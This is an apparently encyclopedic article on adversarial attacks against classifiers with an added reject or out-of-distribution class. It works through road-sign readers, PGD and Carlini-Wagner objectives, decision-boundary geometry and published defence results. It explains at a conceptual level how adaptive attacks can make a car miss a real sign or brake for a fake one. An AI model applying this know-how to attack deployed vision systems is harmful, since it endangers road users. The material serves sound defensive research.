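# Adversarial attacks on classifiers with an added out-of-distribution class

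## What is an out-of-distribution class, and how can an attacker use it?

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An out-of-distribution class is an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. "Distribution" refers to the kind of input that the training data represent. An input from outside it, such as a photograph of a dog given to a classifier of handwritten digits, is an outlier. Researchers have added out-of-distribution classes to catch both outliers and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make the classifier give the output they want.

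The added output has many names in the literature, including null, outlier, dustbin, background, reject and abstain class. We use "extra class" for all of them, and "known classes" for the K classes the classifier is meant to recognise.

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a road-sign classifier for cars that sorted small camera images into 43 types of traffic sign. The classifier had no out-of-distribution class, but its maker could add a 44th output, "not a sign", for billboards, shop logos and other roadside objects.

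### From logits to a label

Given an input x, a classifier with K known classes computes K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x) to z_K(x). The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. This is also the class with the highest logit, because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

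Softmax does not allow the answer "none of these", because the probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, and some class always comes first. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. For example, if a classifier with three classes produces logits of 2, 0.5 and −1, the probabilities are 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 per cent. Subtracting 5 from every logit does not change these percentages, although all three logits are now low.

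Out-of-distribution inputs sometimes produce low-confidence predictions, but not always. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave their classifier ordinary logos, the predicted class changed with the viewing conditions and the average confidence was low. But the classifier assigned plain coloured discs to known classes with high confidence, even though a small change in angle or brightness could change the predicted class.

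### What the extra class adds

The extra class adds one logit, z_{K+1}(x), but doesn't change the softmax or the highest-score rule. Suppose this logit is 0 in both versions of the three-class example. In the first version, the leading known class still has the highest probability, at 71 per cent. In the second, where the known logits are −3, −4.5 and −6, the extra class has the highest probability, at 94 per cent. A real network computes the extra logit from the image, as it does the others, so its value depends on the input and on training.

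Training needs examples with the extra label, and the choice of examples largely determines which inputs the classifier can learn to assign to that class. *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) trains a "dustbin" class on natural outliers and on blends of two images from different known classes. Grosse and colleagues instead give the extra label to adversarial examples in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017).

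*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the probabilities that a classifier with an out-of-distribution class would output if it minimised its expected loss exactly. Let q(x) be the probability that x comes from the known classes and not from the outliers used in training. The ideal classifier gives the extra class a probability of 1 − q(x). It gives each known class k a probability of q(x) · p(k | x, known), where the second factor is the probability of class k given that x comes from a known class.

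Let m be the largest of those conditional probabilities. The extra class wins when 1 − q > qm, that is, when q < 1/(1 + m). For a crisp stop sign, m is close to 1, so the classifier rejects it only if q falls below about one half. For a blurred speed sign that could equally well show 30 or 80, m is 0.5, so the classifier rejects it if q falls below two thirds. Doubt about which sign it is therefore makes "not a sign" a more likely output, even when the evidence that it is a sign has not changed. Also, q only compares valid inputs with the training outliers, so an object unlike either group may fall on either side of the decision boundary, whose position depends on geometry.

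### Thresholds, detectors and dummy classes

Three other designs resemble an extra class closely enough to cause confusion.

Threshold rejection keeps the K outputs and rejects any input whose score falls below a set value. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) studies two common scores, the largest softmax probability and the largest logit. Between the two versions of the three-class example, the largest logit drops from 2 to −3 while the largest probability stays at 78.6 per cent. Threshold rejection needs no outliers in training, and an operator can change the threshold after training. The reader in *DARTS* used this method, discarding any detection with low confidence.

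A separate detector is a second model that only classifies inputs as valid or invalid, while the original classifier supplies the label. This architecture differs little from an extra class for an attacker, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They kept the classifier's logits for the known classes and added an artificial logit equal to the largest known logit multiplied by (D + 1), where D is the detector's raw score. Provided the largest known logit is positive, the artificial logit exceeds it when D is positive, meaning "invalid", and falls below it when D is negative, so a known class wins. The pair therefore behaves as a single classifier with an extra class, and an attack written for either design works on the other. On ordinary outliers, without an attacker, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an extra class, a detector sharing its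 network with the classifier and several score-based methods performed about equally well when all were trained in the same way.

Dummy classes differ in purpose. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) doubles the number of outputs from K to 2K by pairing each known class with a dummy class. If a dummy class scores highest, the system reports the known class paired with it. A road-sign classifier of this type would have one output for "stop" and another for "stop, probably tampered with", and would report a stop sign in either case. It has no output for "not a sign", so it cannot reject a billboard.

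### Adversarial examples

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on outliers and adversarial examples together, give the standard definition. An adversarial example is an input

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

where f(x) is the predicted label, δ is the change and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit. The subscript p selects a way of measuring size. With p = ∞, the measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so if values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 lets every value move by up to 3 per cent of the range. With p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images.

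An attacker may try to cause any change of label, as in the formula (an untargeted attack), or to produce one particular label, such as "speed limit 60" for a stop sign (a targeted attack). The extra class makes it less clear whether an untargeted attack has succeeded. If the classifier labels an altered stop sign "not a sign", the attack succeeds under the formula because the label has changed, yet the defence has worked as its designers intended. Reported robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still handled correctly under a stated attack and limit, therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts rejection as correct.

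Attackers normally find δ by following gradients. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Choose an objective L that grows as the attacker gets closer to the desired output, and compute its gradient, which gives the effect on L of a small change to each pixel value.
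3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises L.
4. If any value has moved further than ε from its original, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, commonly for ten or more rounds.

With the limit on the largest pixel change, steps 2 to 4 amount to a single line:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n))\big)$$

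Enevoldsen and colleagues write the update in this form but use an older name, the Basic Iterative Method. A single large step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, which takes less computation and is usually weaker. They tested single-step and iterative attacks on a detector that applies a threshold to the largest logit. Using a published network that others had trained on 20 classes of small photographs, they measured how often a random image from a known class scored as more familiar than a random image from an unknown one. Without an attack the figure was 0.83. One gradient step on the unknown images, with ε = 0.07, lowered it to 0.12. An iterative attack with the same limit, which adapted the step size pixel by pixel, lowered it to 0.01. This was one network and one dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust a defence tested only against single-step attacks.

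Instead of fixing ε in advance, Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that produces the target label. It minimises the squared distance from the original plus a penalty that stays high until the target's logit exceeds all the others. Researchers report the results as an average distortion, so they can claim that a defence forces the attacker to alter the image more, even if the attack's success rate remains at 100 per cent.

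### What the attacker knows

Computing gradients requires access to a network, though not necessarily to the one under attack. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the defence and, in the road-sign case, builds adversarial examples against the original 43-output reader. A limited-knowledge attacker knows about the extra class and the training method, but has neither the parameters nor the exact training data. The standard approach is then to train a substitute network in the same way on similar data, attack it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example for one network to fool another. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the parameters and can compute gradients through every output, including the 44th, "not a sign". The more common terms "white-box" and "black-box" roughly correspond to full access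 and no access to the target network.

Sitawarin and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect knowledge for cars on the grounds that an attacker could buy or rent the vehicle, query its reader on a suitable set of images and train a close copy. The assumption also makes the test more informative. Any defence should stop an attacker who does not know about it, so stopping one shows little, whereas a defence that withstands a well-built attack with full knowledge should withstand weaker ones too. The attack must be well built because Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An adaptive attack avoids this by using an objective written for the particular defence. The dustbin proposal of 2018 claims a benefit against black-box examples, but even if that claim is entirely correct, it does not establish whether the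 defence withstands an adaptive white-box attack.

### Three attacks

An extra class adds a boundary between "known" and "unknown" to the boundaries among the known classes. An attacker can push an input from known to unknown, push one from unknown to known, or try to avoid crossing that boundary. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues describes the same three options.

| Attack | Starting input | Output sought | Harm in the road-sign example |
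|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the extra class | A valid input: a real stop sign, slightly altered | A wrong known class: "speed limit 60" | The car acts on the wrong instruction |
| False acceptance | An outlier: a logo or billboard, altered or not | Any known class, or a chosen one: "stop" | The car brakes for a sign that does not exist |
| False rejection | A valid input: a real stop sign, slightly altered | The extra class: "not a sign" | The car ignores a sign that does exist |

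PGD uses a different objective for each attack. For false rejection, the objective is the extra logit minus the largest known logit, and the attack succeeds once this difference is positive. For false acceptance, the sign is reversed. For evasion, the logit of the chosen wrong class must exceed those of both the true class and the extra class. If the attacker leaves the extra logit out of the objective, the stop sign may end up classified as "not a sign".

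The perturbation limit also matters less for false acceptance. A small ε is meant to ensure that a human still sees the original sign, but a billboard has no original sign meaning to preserve. In one of their attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues started with a blank disc and set no limit on the colours the optimiser could use inside a shape such as a heart or a line of text.

False acceptance can happen without an attacker. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a road-sign reader that can return "unknown", partly through a hand-written rule for small advertisements. It returned "unknown" for one unfamiliar direction board, with 91 per cent confidence, and "direction" for a large decorative board, with 89 per cent. Attacks that cause false acceptance deliberately can be more dangerous. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against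 Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign readers classify as signs. They describe a hypothetical rear-end collision caused by a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway. In their system-level evaluation, they report that the attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

The harm also depends on the rest of the vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods for hiding real signs on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign has to be detected only once. If the moments were independent,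 which successive video frames are not, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding a sign at each of ten moments would hide it throughout in 35 per cent of cases. An attack with only a 10 per cent chance of creating a false sign at each moment would succeed at least once in 65 per cent. These systems locate signs within a whole scene and the study did not test an extra class, so the figures do not apply directly to classifiers that have one. But wherever a system keeps its first positive answer, false rejection is probably still harder to cause than false acceptance.

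## How does the extra class change the decision boundaries?

If a classifier's existing logits stay fixed, an extra class can only take inputs away from the known classes. Let R_k be the region where known class k wins without the extra class, that is, the set of inputs for which z_k(x) is larger than every other known logit. Once the extra class is present, class k must beat its logit as well, so the new region is

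$$R'_k = R_k \cap \{x : z_k(x) > z_{K+1}(x)\} \subseteq R_k$$

No input can move from one known class to another, because the order of the known logits stays the same. In the road-sign reader, every camera image either keeps its old sign label or becomes "not a sign". The same is true with several extra classes, since the largest of their logits acts like a single extra logit.

Take a valid input x that the classifier labels correctly with and without the extra class, and let d(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point of a region S. Any norm will do. Each wrong known region R_j has shrunk or stayed the same, so

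$$d(x, R'_j) \ge d(x, R_j)$$

and x is never nearer to a wrong known class than it was. Now consider the closest point where the original classifier gave a wrong label. The new classifier either gives the same wrong label there or rejects the input, and for a valid input both outputs are wrong. Writing R_rej for the rejected region, this gives

$$\min\Big(d(x, R_{\mathrm{rej}}),\ \min_j d(x, R'_j)\Big) \le \min_j d(x, R_j)$$

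so x is never farther from some wrong output than it was.

These inequalities hold for every network but don't give the size of the change. Evasion becomes harder only if the extra class covers the part of the wrong region closest to x. Without an attack, accuracy on valid inputs cannot rise, because the extra class is never the correct label for them.

### Two examples on a line

Suppose an input is a single number x and there are two known classes, A and B, with logits z_A = −x and z_B = x. The classifier outputs B for positive numbers and A for negative ones. The input x = 3 belongs to B, and an attacker must move it by 3 to reach the boundary with A.

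Adding a class R with the constant logit z_R = 1 creates a rejected band from −1 to 1, where both known logits are below 1. The input x = 3 now reaches this band after a move of 2 and reaches A only after a move of 4. An attacker with a perturbation limit of 2.5 could not change the prediction before, but can now cause a false rejection. With a limit of 3.5, an attacker could previously change the prediction from B to A, but can now only cause a false rejection. With a limit of 4.5, an attacker can still change the prediction to A and can also cause a false rejection.

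If the extra class has a constant logit c between 0 and 3, the input x = 3 is 3 − c from the rejection region and 3 + c from A. Each unit added to c therefore means an attacker must move the input one unit farther to evade detection as B, but one unit less to cause a false rejection. A larger c also makes the classifier reject more unattacked inputs. With c = 1, it rejects x = 0.5, which it used to label B. Rejecting inputs whose largest known logit is below c gives the same boundaries, because that logit is |x| here and the classifier rejects whenever |x| < c.

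If the extra logit is instead z_R = 2|x| − 6, it exceeds the largest known logit only when |x| > 6, so the classifier rejects inputs far from zero and accepts the rest. The input x = 4 is 2 away from rejection. Reaching A still takes a move of 4, as it did without the extra class, because the path from 4 to 0 never enters the rejected region. This extra class therefore makes false rejection possible without making evasion harder.

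The two extra logits differ in whether z_A overtakes z_B or z_R last. Starting from x = 4 with z_R = 2|x| − 6, z_A overtakes z_R after a move of 2 and z_B after a move of 4, so the boundary between A and B sets the distance the attacker must move. With z_R = 1, z_A still overtakes z_B after a move of 4 but needs a move of 5 to overtake z_R, so the extra class sets the distance.

| Extra logit | Rejected inputs | Distance from x = 4 to rejection | Distance from x = 4 to A |
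|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 4 |
| 1 | \|x\| < 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2\|x\| − 6 | \|x\| > 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The larger of 1 and 2\|x\| − 6 | \|x\| < 1 or \|x\| > 6 | 2 | 5 |

Rejecting the outer region helps prevent false acceptance of extreme inputs. Without an extra class, or with the constant logit z_R = 1, the classifier labels x = 50 as B with a probability of almost 100 per cent, even if no valid input was ever larger than 5. With the growing logit z_R = 2|x| − 6, it rejects that input. The constant logit hinders evasion instead, so a designer who wants both protections has to reject in both regions.

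On a line, a short band is enough to separate A from B. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit 60" is a surface with almost as many dimensions as the image, and a gap in the rejected band near a particular stop sign leaves the attacker a way through. The distance from a valid image to rejection also depends on more than the gap between the logits. For a small change, a first-order estimate is

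$$d(x, R_{\mathrm{rej}}) \approx \frac{z_k(x) - z_{K+1}(x)}{\|\nabla z_k(x) - \nabla z_{K+1}(x)\|}$$

where the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient difference if the attacker's limit is Euclidean, and the sum of its absolute values if the limit applies to each pixel separately. In the example with z_R = 2|x| − 6, the estimate at x = 4 is (4 − 2)/|1 − 2| = 2, which is exact because the logits are straight lines there. If the logits differ by the same amount but the gradients differ more, rejection is closer.

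### Why joint retraining removes the guarantee

The logits for the K known classes stay fixed in some designs, such as a separate detector attached to an unchanged classifier or an extra output trained on top of a frozen network. Usually, however, developers train all K + 1 outputs together, which changes the known-class logits too.

The training loss makes changes to the decision boundaries unavoidable. When the network trains on an outlier labeled with the extra class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each known class's logit z_j equals p_j, the probability the network gives that class. A training step therefore lowers every known class's logit at that input, the largest one most strongly, and raises the extra class's logit. The outputs share their earlier layers, so the same step also changes the logits of valid inputs.

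A small change in a known class's logit can break the guarantee. With z_R = 1 again, if retraining raises A's logit to z_A = 1.5 − x and leaves z_B = x unchanged, class A wins below 0.5, the extra class wins from 0.5 to 1, and B wins above 1. The input x = 3 now becomes A after a move of 2.5, compared with 3 before the extra class was added. A rejected band still lies between the two known classes, but A has gained inputs that used to belong to B.

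Bitterwolf and colleagues offer evidence that known-class outputs change in practice. They trained a network with K ordinary outputs and one more that distinguished valid images from outliers. The two tasks had separate loss terms and shared only the earlier layers. The researchers then ignored the added output and tested how well the largest known-class probability separated valid images from outliers. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of valid images passed, then counted the outliers that also passed.

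On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an average of 53 per cent of outliers passed with an ordinary classifier and 29 per cent with the jointly trained one. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the average hardly changed, but the share of random-noise images that passed rose from 23 to 98 per cent. Over five training runs that share averaged 81 per cent with a standard deviation of 32 points, so chance in training has a large effect on how much noise passes. The experiment shows that the premise of the shrinking-region argument fails, but it did not measure distances to decision boundaries, so it leaves open whether evasion becomes easier or harder.

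Joint training can also improve accuracy on the known classes, which is impossible if their logits stay fixed when the extra class is added. In one comparison, a CIFAR-100 classifier with a true extra class had an accuracy of 77.6 per cent, against 77.2 per cent for the ordinary classifier, although a difference this small is within the usual variation between runs.

### How the training outliers fix the region

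The ideal classifier described earlier rejects x when q(x) < 1/(1 + m), where q(x) is the probability that x is valid and m is that of the leading class if it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues express q through the densities of the two kinds of training data:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{known})}{p(x \mid \text{known}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{outlier})}$$

Here λ is the ratio of outliers to valid inputs in training, or the relative weight of their losses. Putting this into the rejection rule shows that the extra class wins when

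$$\lambda\, p(x \mid \text{outlier}) > m\, p(x \mid \text{known})$$

The ideal boundary of the out-of-distribution class runs where the weighted density of outliers equals the largest density contributed by any known class. Moving the outliers moves this boundary, even if the valid data stay the same.

This is easy to calculate on a line. Suppose half the valid inputs come from class A, which is normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and half come from class B, which is normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the outliers are uniformly distributed from −10 to 10 and that λ = 1. The ideal probabilities are then as follows.

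| Input | A | B | Extra class | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 4% | 4% | 92% | Rejected |
| x = 3 | 0% | 80% | 20% | B |
| x = 5 | 0% | 35% | 65% | Rejected |

The classifier assigns inputs between 1.34 and 4.66 to class B, and inputs in the mirror image of that interval to class A. It rejects about 10 per cent of valid inputs even when there is no attack. With λ = 0.1, B's interval widens to 0.29–5.71 and the rejection rate falls below 1 per cent. With λ = 2, the interval shrinks to 1.83–4.17 and the rejection rate rises to 24 per cent.

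Other choices of outliers reproduce the two earlier examples. If the outliers all lie between −1 and 1, the ideal classifier rejects exactly that band, as it did with z_R = 1. If they lie only between −10 and −6 and between 6 and 10, it rejects those outer ranges, and A and B still meet at 0. Evasion from x = 4 is then as easy as without the extra class, no matter how long the classifier is trained.

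None of these cases has outliers beyond 10. The normal distribution still gives valid inputs a tiny density there, so q equals 1 and the ideal classifier labels x = 50 as B with complete confidence. If the valid density were also zero, the formula would give 0/0, so Bitterwolf and colleagues define q only where at least one kind of training data can occur. A real network still produces an output where neither kind can occur, but the ideal solution does not determine what that output should be.

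Their CIFAR-10 experiments show how much this matters with real images. They trained an extra class on three sets of outliers: SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; OpenImages, which contains about nine million varied photographs; and 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn over offensive content, from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They used the extra class's probability as the score and again set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of valid images. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted.

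| Training outliers | House numbers | Random noise | Classrooms | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0 | 100 | 53 | 68 | 55 |
| OpenImages | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

The classifier trained with house numbers (SVHN) as outliers rejected every new house number but accepted every image of pure noise. Training with OpenImages worked well on most tests but did worse than SVHN on CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble the valid ones. 80 Million Tiny Images did far better on CIFAR-100, probably because its pictures come from the same source as the valid ones and differ mainly in what they show. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different resizing method can let a network easily separate valid images from outliers in training and then fail on other outliers.

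Using uniform random noise as the outliers does not solve this problem in practice. Noise can in theory produce any image, so q is defined for every image. But the chance that it produces anything like a photograph is negligible, so training provides no examples near the places where the boundary matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, which for an ideal model gives the same ranking as an extra class trained on that noise. The detector separated the two perfectly. On seven other kinds of outlier, however, it scored a random valid image as more valid than a random outlier only 46 per cent of the time on average, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

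The weight λ also mattered in practice, though less directly than on the line. In theory, λ shifts the boundary but does not change how inputs rank by q, so resetting the threshold to accept 95 per cent of valid images should cancel its effect when q is the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a score that combines q with the confidence of the known classes, and found only minor differences on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, classifiers accepted 67 per cent of house numbers with λ = 0.1 but 37 per cent with λ = 1, which suggests that an outlier set needs enough weight as well as enough variety.

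### Far from the training data

A network's behavior beyond its training data depends on its architecture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result about networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

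The proof follows an input as someone multiplies it by an ever larger number α:

1. There are finitely many regions, so from some point on αx stays inside a single one that extends to infinity.
2. In that region each logit has the form α·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction of x and the constant a_k does not depend on α.
3. Unless two classes have identical linear parts in the region, their slopes differ in almost every direction, so one class has the largest slope.
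4. The lead of that class over every other grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on identical linear parts very weak, because normal training is unlikely to violate it in all the unbounded regions. But the theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A "confident classifier" is an alternative to adding an extra class. It keeps its K outputs and is trained to give every known class the same probability on generated outliers close to the valid data. Its designers assumed that low confidence near the data would spread to everything farther away. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) finds that such a classifier almost always has outliers on which it is highly confident, and recommends an explicit reject class.

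The line shows why the low confidence does not extend far beyond the training outliers. Suppose that z_B − z_A is 3 at x = 3 and that training on outliers near x = 6 has brought it down to 0 there. If the network has no bends beyond that point, the difference continues in a straight line. With a slope of −1, it reaches −4 at x = 10, and the classifier labels that input A with 98 per cent confidence. The classifier would stay uncertain for all larger x only if the two logits had exactly equal slopes, because even a slight difference in slope would eventually produce near-certainty.

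The theorem applies to K + 1 outputs just as it does to K, so confidence in some class still approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction. But if that class is the extra one, high confidence is correct. The extra logit only needs to have the largest slope, and small errors in the slope do no harm as long as the order stays the same. This is a good argument for a reject class, but it doesn't prove that training will produce the right order. For example, if z_R = 1, its slope is 0 and the classifier still chooses B at x = 50.

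In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, a follow-up to the analysis, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) aim to enclose each known class in a bounded region. An ordinary classifier with four known classes divides the whole plane among them, and each region extends to infinity. A fifth class trained on outliers all around the data can enclose the known classes, but the outliers must surround the data completely, which is difficult. Vernekar and colleagues assume that valid images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and they generate outliers both off that surface and on it, beyond the edge of the data. For handwritten digits, they modelled the surface with 8 dimensions in a space of 784 pixel values, which leaves 776 independent directions that lead away from it at each image.

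In tests on digits, with 95 per cent of valid images accepted, the classifier with the extra class accepted 1.6 per cent of images of handwritten letters, against 31 per cent for the confident classifier. Adding the class lowered accuracy on the digits from 99.0 to 98.9 per cent. Another test used random points on a sphere whose radius was the distance from the origin to the farthest valid image. The classifier with the extra class accepted none of these, while the confident classifier accepted 22 per cent. The points are no farther from the origin than the farthest training image, so they are a mild test of behaviour at a distance. The two methods also used different outliers as well as different outputs, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of the extra class.

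Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested the far region with images of random noise that they either multiplied by 10,000 or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. They trained one classifier with an ordinary extra class and another with Outlier Exposure, a method that, like the confident classifier, aims for equal known-class probabilities on outliers. Both used the same 300,000 outlier images and network design.

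With CIFAR-10 as the valid data and 95 per cent of valid images accepted, Outlier Exposure accepted all the far-away inputs of both types. Averaged over five training runs, the extra class accepted 20 per cent of the multiplied images and 40 per cent of those moved in a random direction. The error bars of 20 and 24.5 points match what would result if it accepted every multiplied image in one run and every moved image in two, and none in the other runs. The slope argument predicts this pattern if training gives the extra logit the largest slope in only some runs. But when the valid data were small pictures of clothing, both methods accepted every input moved in a random direction.

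Rashid and colleagues remove this dependence on chance by changing the formula for the extra logit. The last layer of a network computes each known logit as a weighted sum of features G(x), plus a constant. Their extra logit uses the squares of the same features, with weights that must be positive:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = w^\top G(x)^2 + b, \qquad w > 0$$

If the features grow without limit, their squares outgrow any weighted sum of the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class provably has the largest logit in almost every direction once the input is far enough away. On the line, z_R = x² − 30 rejects exactly the inputs with |x| > 6, just as 2|x| − 6 does. But if retraining made B's logit steeper, say z_B = 3x, then for positive x the extra logit 2|x| − 6 would never exceed it, whereas x² − 30 would exceed it beyond about x = 7.2.

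In experiments, this design accepted none of the far-away inputs on any of five datasets. On ordinary outlier images, which stay within the normal pixel range, it did about as well as a plain extra class. It accepted 6.0 per cent of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.7 per cent for the plain extra class, and 25.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.5. Some networks instead keep the logits bounded with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each input. Their confidence can still be high, but it cannot get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

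The proof covers inputs that move arbitrarily far from the data, but an attacker who alters a stop sign usually keeps the input close to the data. With z_R = x² − 30, moving the input x = 4 by 4 still changes its classification to A. Rashid and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, but they suggest training on them as future work.

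## Does an extra class trained on adversarial examples stop attacks?

The position of the extra class depends on the outliers used to train it, so a designer can train it on adversarial examples to help it catch them. The class then catches many attacks designed without accounting for it, but attackers who include its logit in their objective have evaded it with only slightly larger changes to the image.

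In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect an extra class to help. They argued that an adversarial example cannot follow the distribution the classifier learned from its training data, because the classifier would then label it correctly. If the two distributions differ, a network should be able to learn the difference. But this reasoning applies to adversarial examples for an existing network. Training an extra class on them produces a new network with new boundaries and its own adversarial examples, and the argument does not guarantee that the extra class covers those too.

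### Training on another network's mistakes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with K outputs.
2. Attack it, starting from the training images, and keep the adversarial examples.
3. Give all of these the extra label, whichever attack produced them.
4. Train a new network with K + 1 outputs on the valid and adversarial images together. Two thirds of every batch are valid images and one third are adversarial.

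Grosse and colleagues then attacked the new network, this time starting from test images. They used the single-step fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach. The saliency-map attack repeatedly changes the pixel that most raises the target class's score, so it alters few pixels. It always targeted the strongest wrong class among the known ones, never the extra class. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave a wrong known label.

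The main tests used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The figures are percentages of adversarial examples.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Rejected | Given the original label | Given a wrong known label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | Fast gradient, ε = 0.2 | 99.78 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Fast gradient | Fast gradient, ε = 0.4 | 99.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
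| Saliency map | Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 83.76 | 0.02 | 16.22 |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient, ε = 0.1 | 77.16 | 2.04 | 20.8 |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient, ε = 0.4 | 98.45 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| Fast gradient | Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 9.63 | 0 | 90.37 |

When the test attack matched the training attack, the extra class rejected at least 99.78 per cent of fast-gradient examples and 83.76 per cent of saliency-map examples. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2 per cent to between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent, and the network rejected about 0.5 per cent of these digits.

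The most damaging result is in the last row, where a class trained on fast-gradient examples missed 90.37 per cent of saliency-map examples. Training on saliency-map examples did help against fast-gradient ones. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two kinds lie in different places. After training on saliency-map examples, but not after training on fast-gradient ones, the network put many valid digits in the extra class that it would otherwise have confused with another digit. Saliency-map examples may therefore lie between the known classes, and fast-gradient examples off to one side. On the line from the previous section, a class trained on saliency-map examples would then act like the rejected band from −1 to 1, while one trained on fast-gradient examples would reject only |x| > 6 and leave A and B sharing a boundary at 0.

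The attack's objective probably also contributed to the fast-gradient figures. An untargeted step raises the loss on the true class, and moving an image towards the extra class does this just as well as moving it towards a wrong digit. The attack may therefore have pushed many images into the extra class.

Results on other data were mixed. Drebin is a collection of Android apps, some of them malicious, which Grosse and colleagues described by 955 yes-or-no features. The saliency-map attack changed an average of 2.3 features per app and made an ordinary network misclassify nearly every one. The extra class did not lower that success rate, but it raised the average to 5.8 features. On a medical dataset with five measurements per patient, a linear model with an extra class misclassified 87.2 per cent of the strongest fast-gradient examples, while a small neural network misclassified 0.7 per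 cent. A linear model may be too simple to separate out the adversarial examples.

### Blocking transferred attacks

Grosse and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, using substitute models trained on the defender's own data. Saliency-map examples fooled the defended digit classifier 2.7 per cent of the time when the substitute had no extra class and 6.7 per cent of the time when it had one. On Drebin, the rates were 0.8 per cent without the extra class and 35.8 per cent with it. An attacker who knows only that the defender uses an extra class can therefore do far better by adding one to the substitute.

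In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) tried to stop only transferred attacks. They focused on classifiers that companies host remotely, where outsiders can see the labels but not the parameters. They added a class called NULL and gave it a higher probability in the training labels when the perturbation was larger. They graded the labels this way because valid test images also differ a little from the training images, and a network that learned to reject every small difference would reject many of them.

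To set the NULL probability, Hosseini and colleagues first train the network briefly on valid images. They then attack a separate set of images one pixel at a time until each label changes. If 30 per cent of these images have changed label by the time the attack has altered 5 per cent of the pixels, a training image with 5 per cent of its pixels altered gets a NULL probability of 30 per cent. For digits, the true class receives nine tenths of the remainder, or 63 per cent, and the nine other digits share the other 7 per cent. Once the NULL probability passes about 47 per cent, it exceeds the probability of the true class. The network should therefore keep the original label for small changes and switch to NULL for larger ones.

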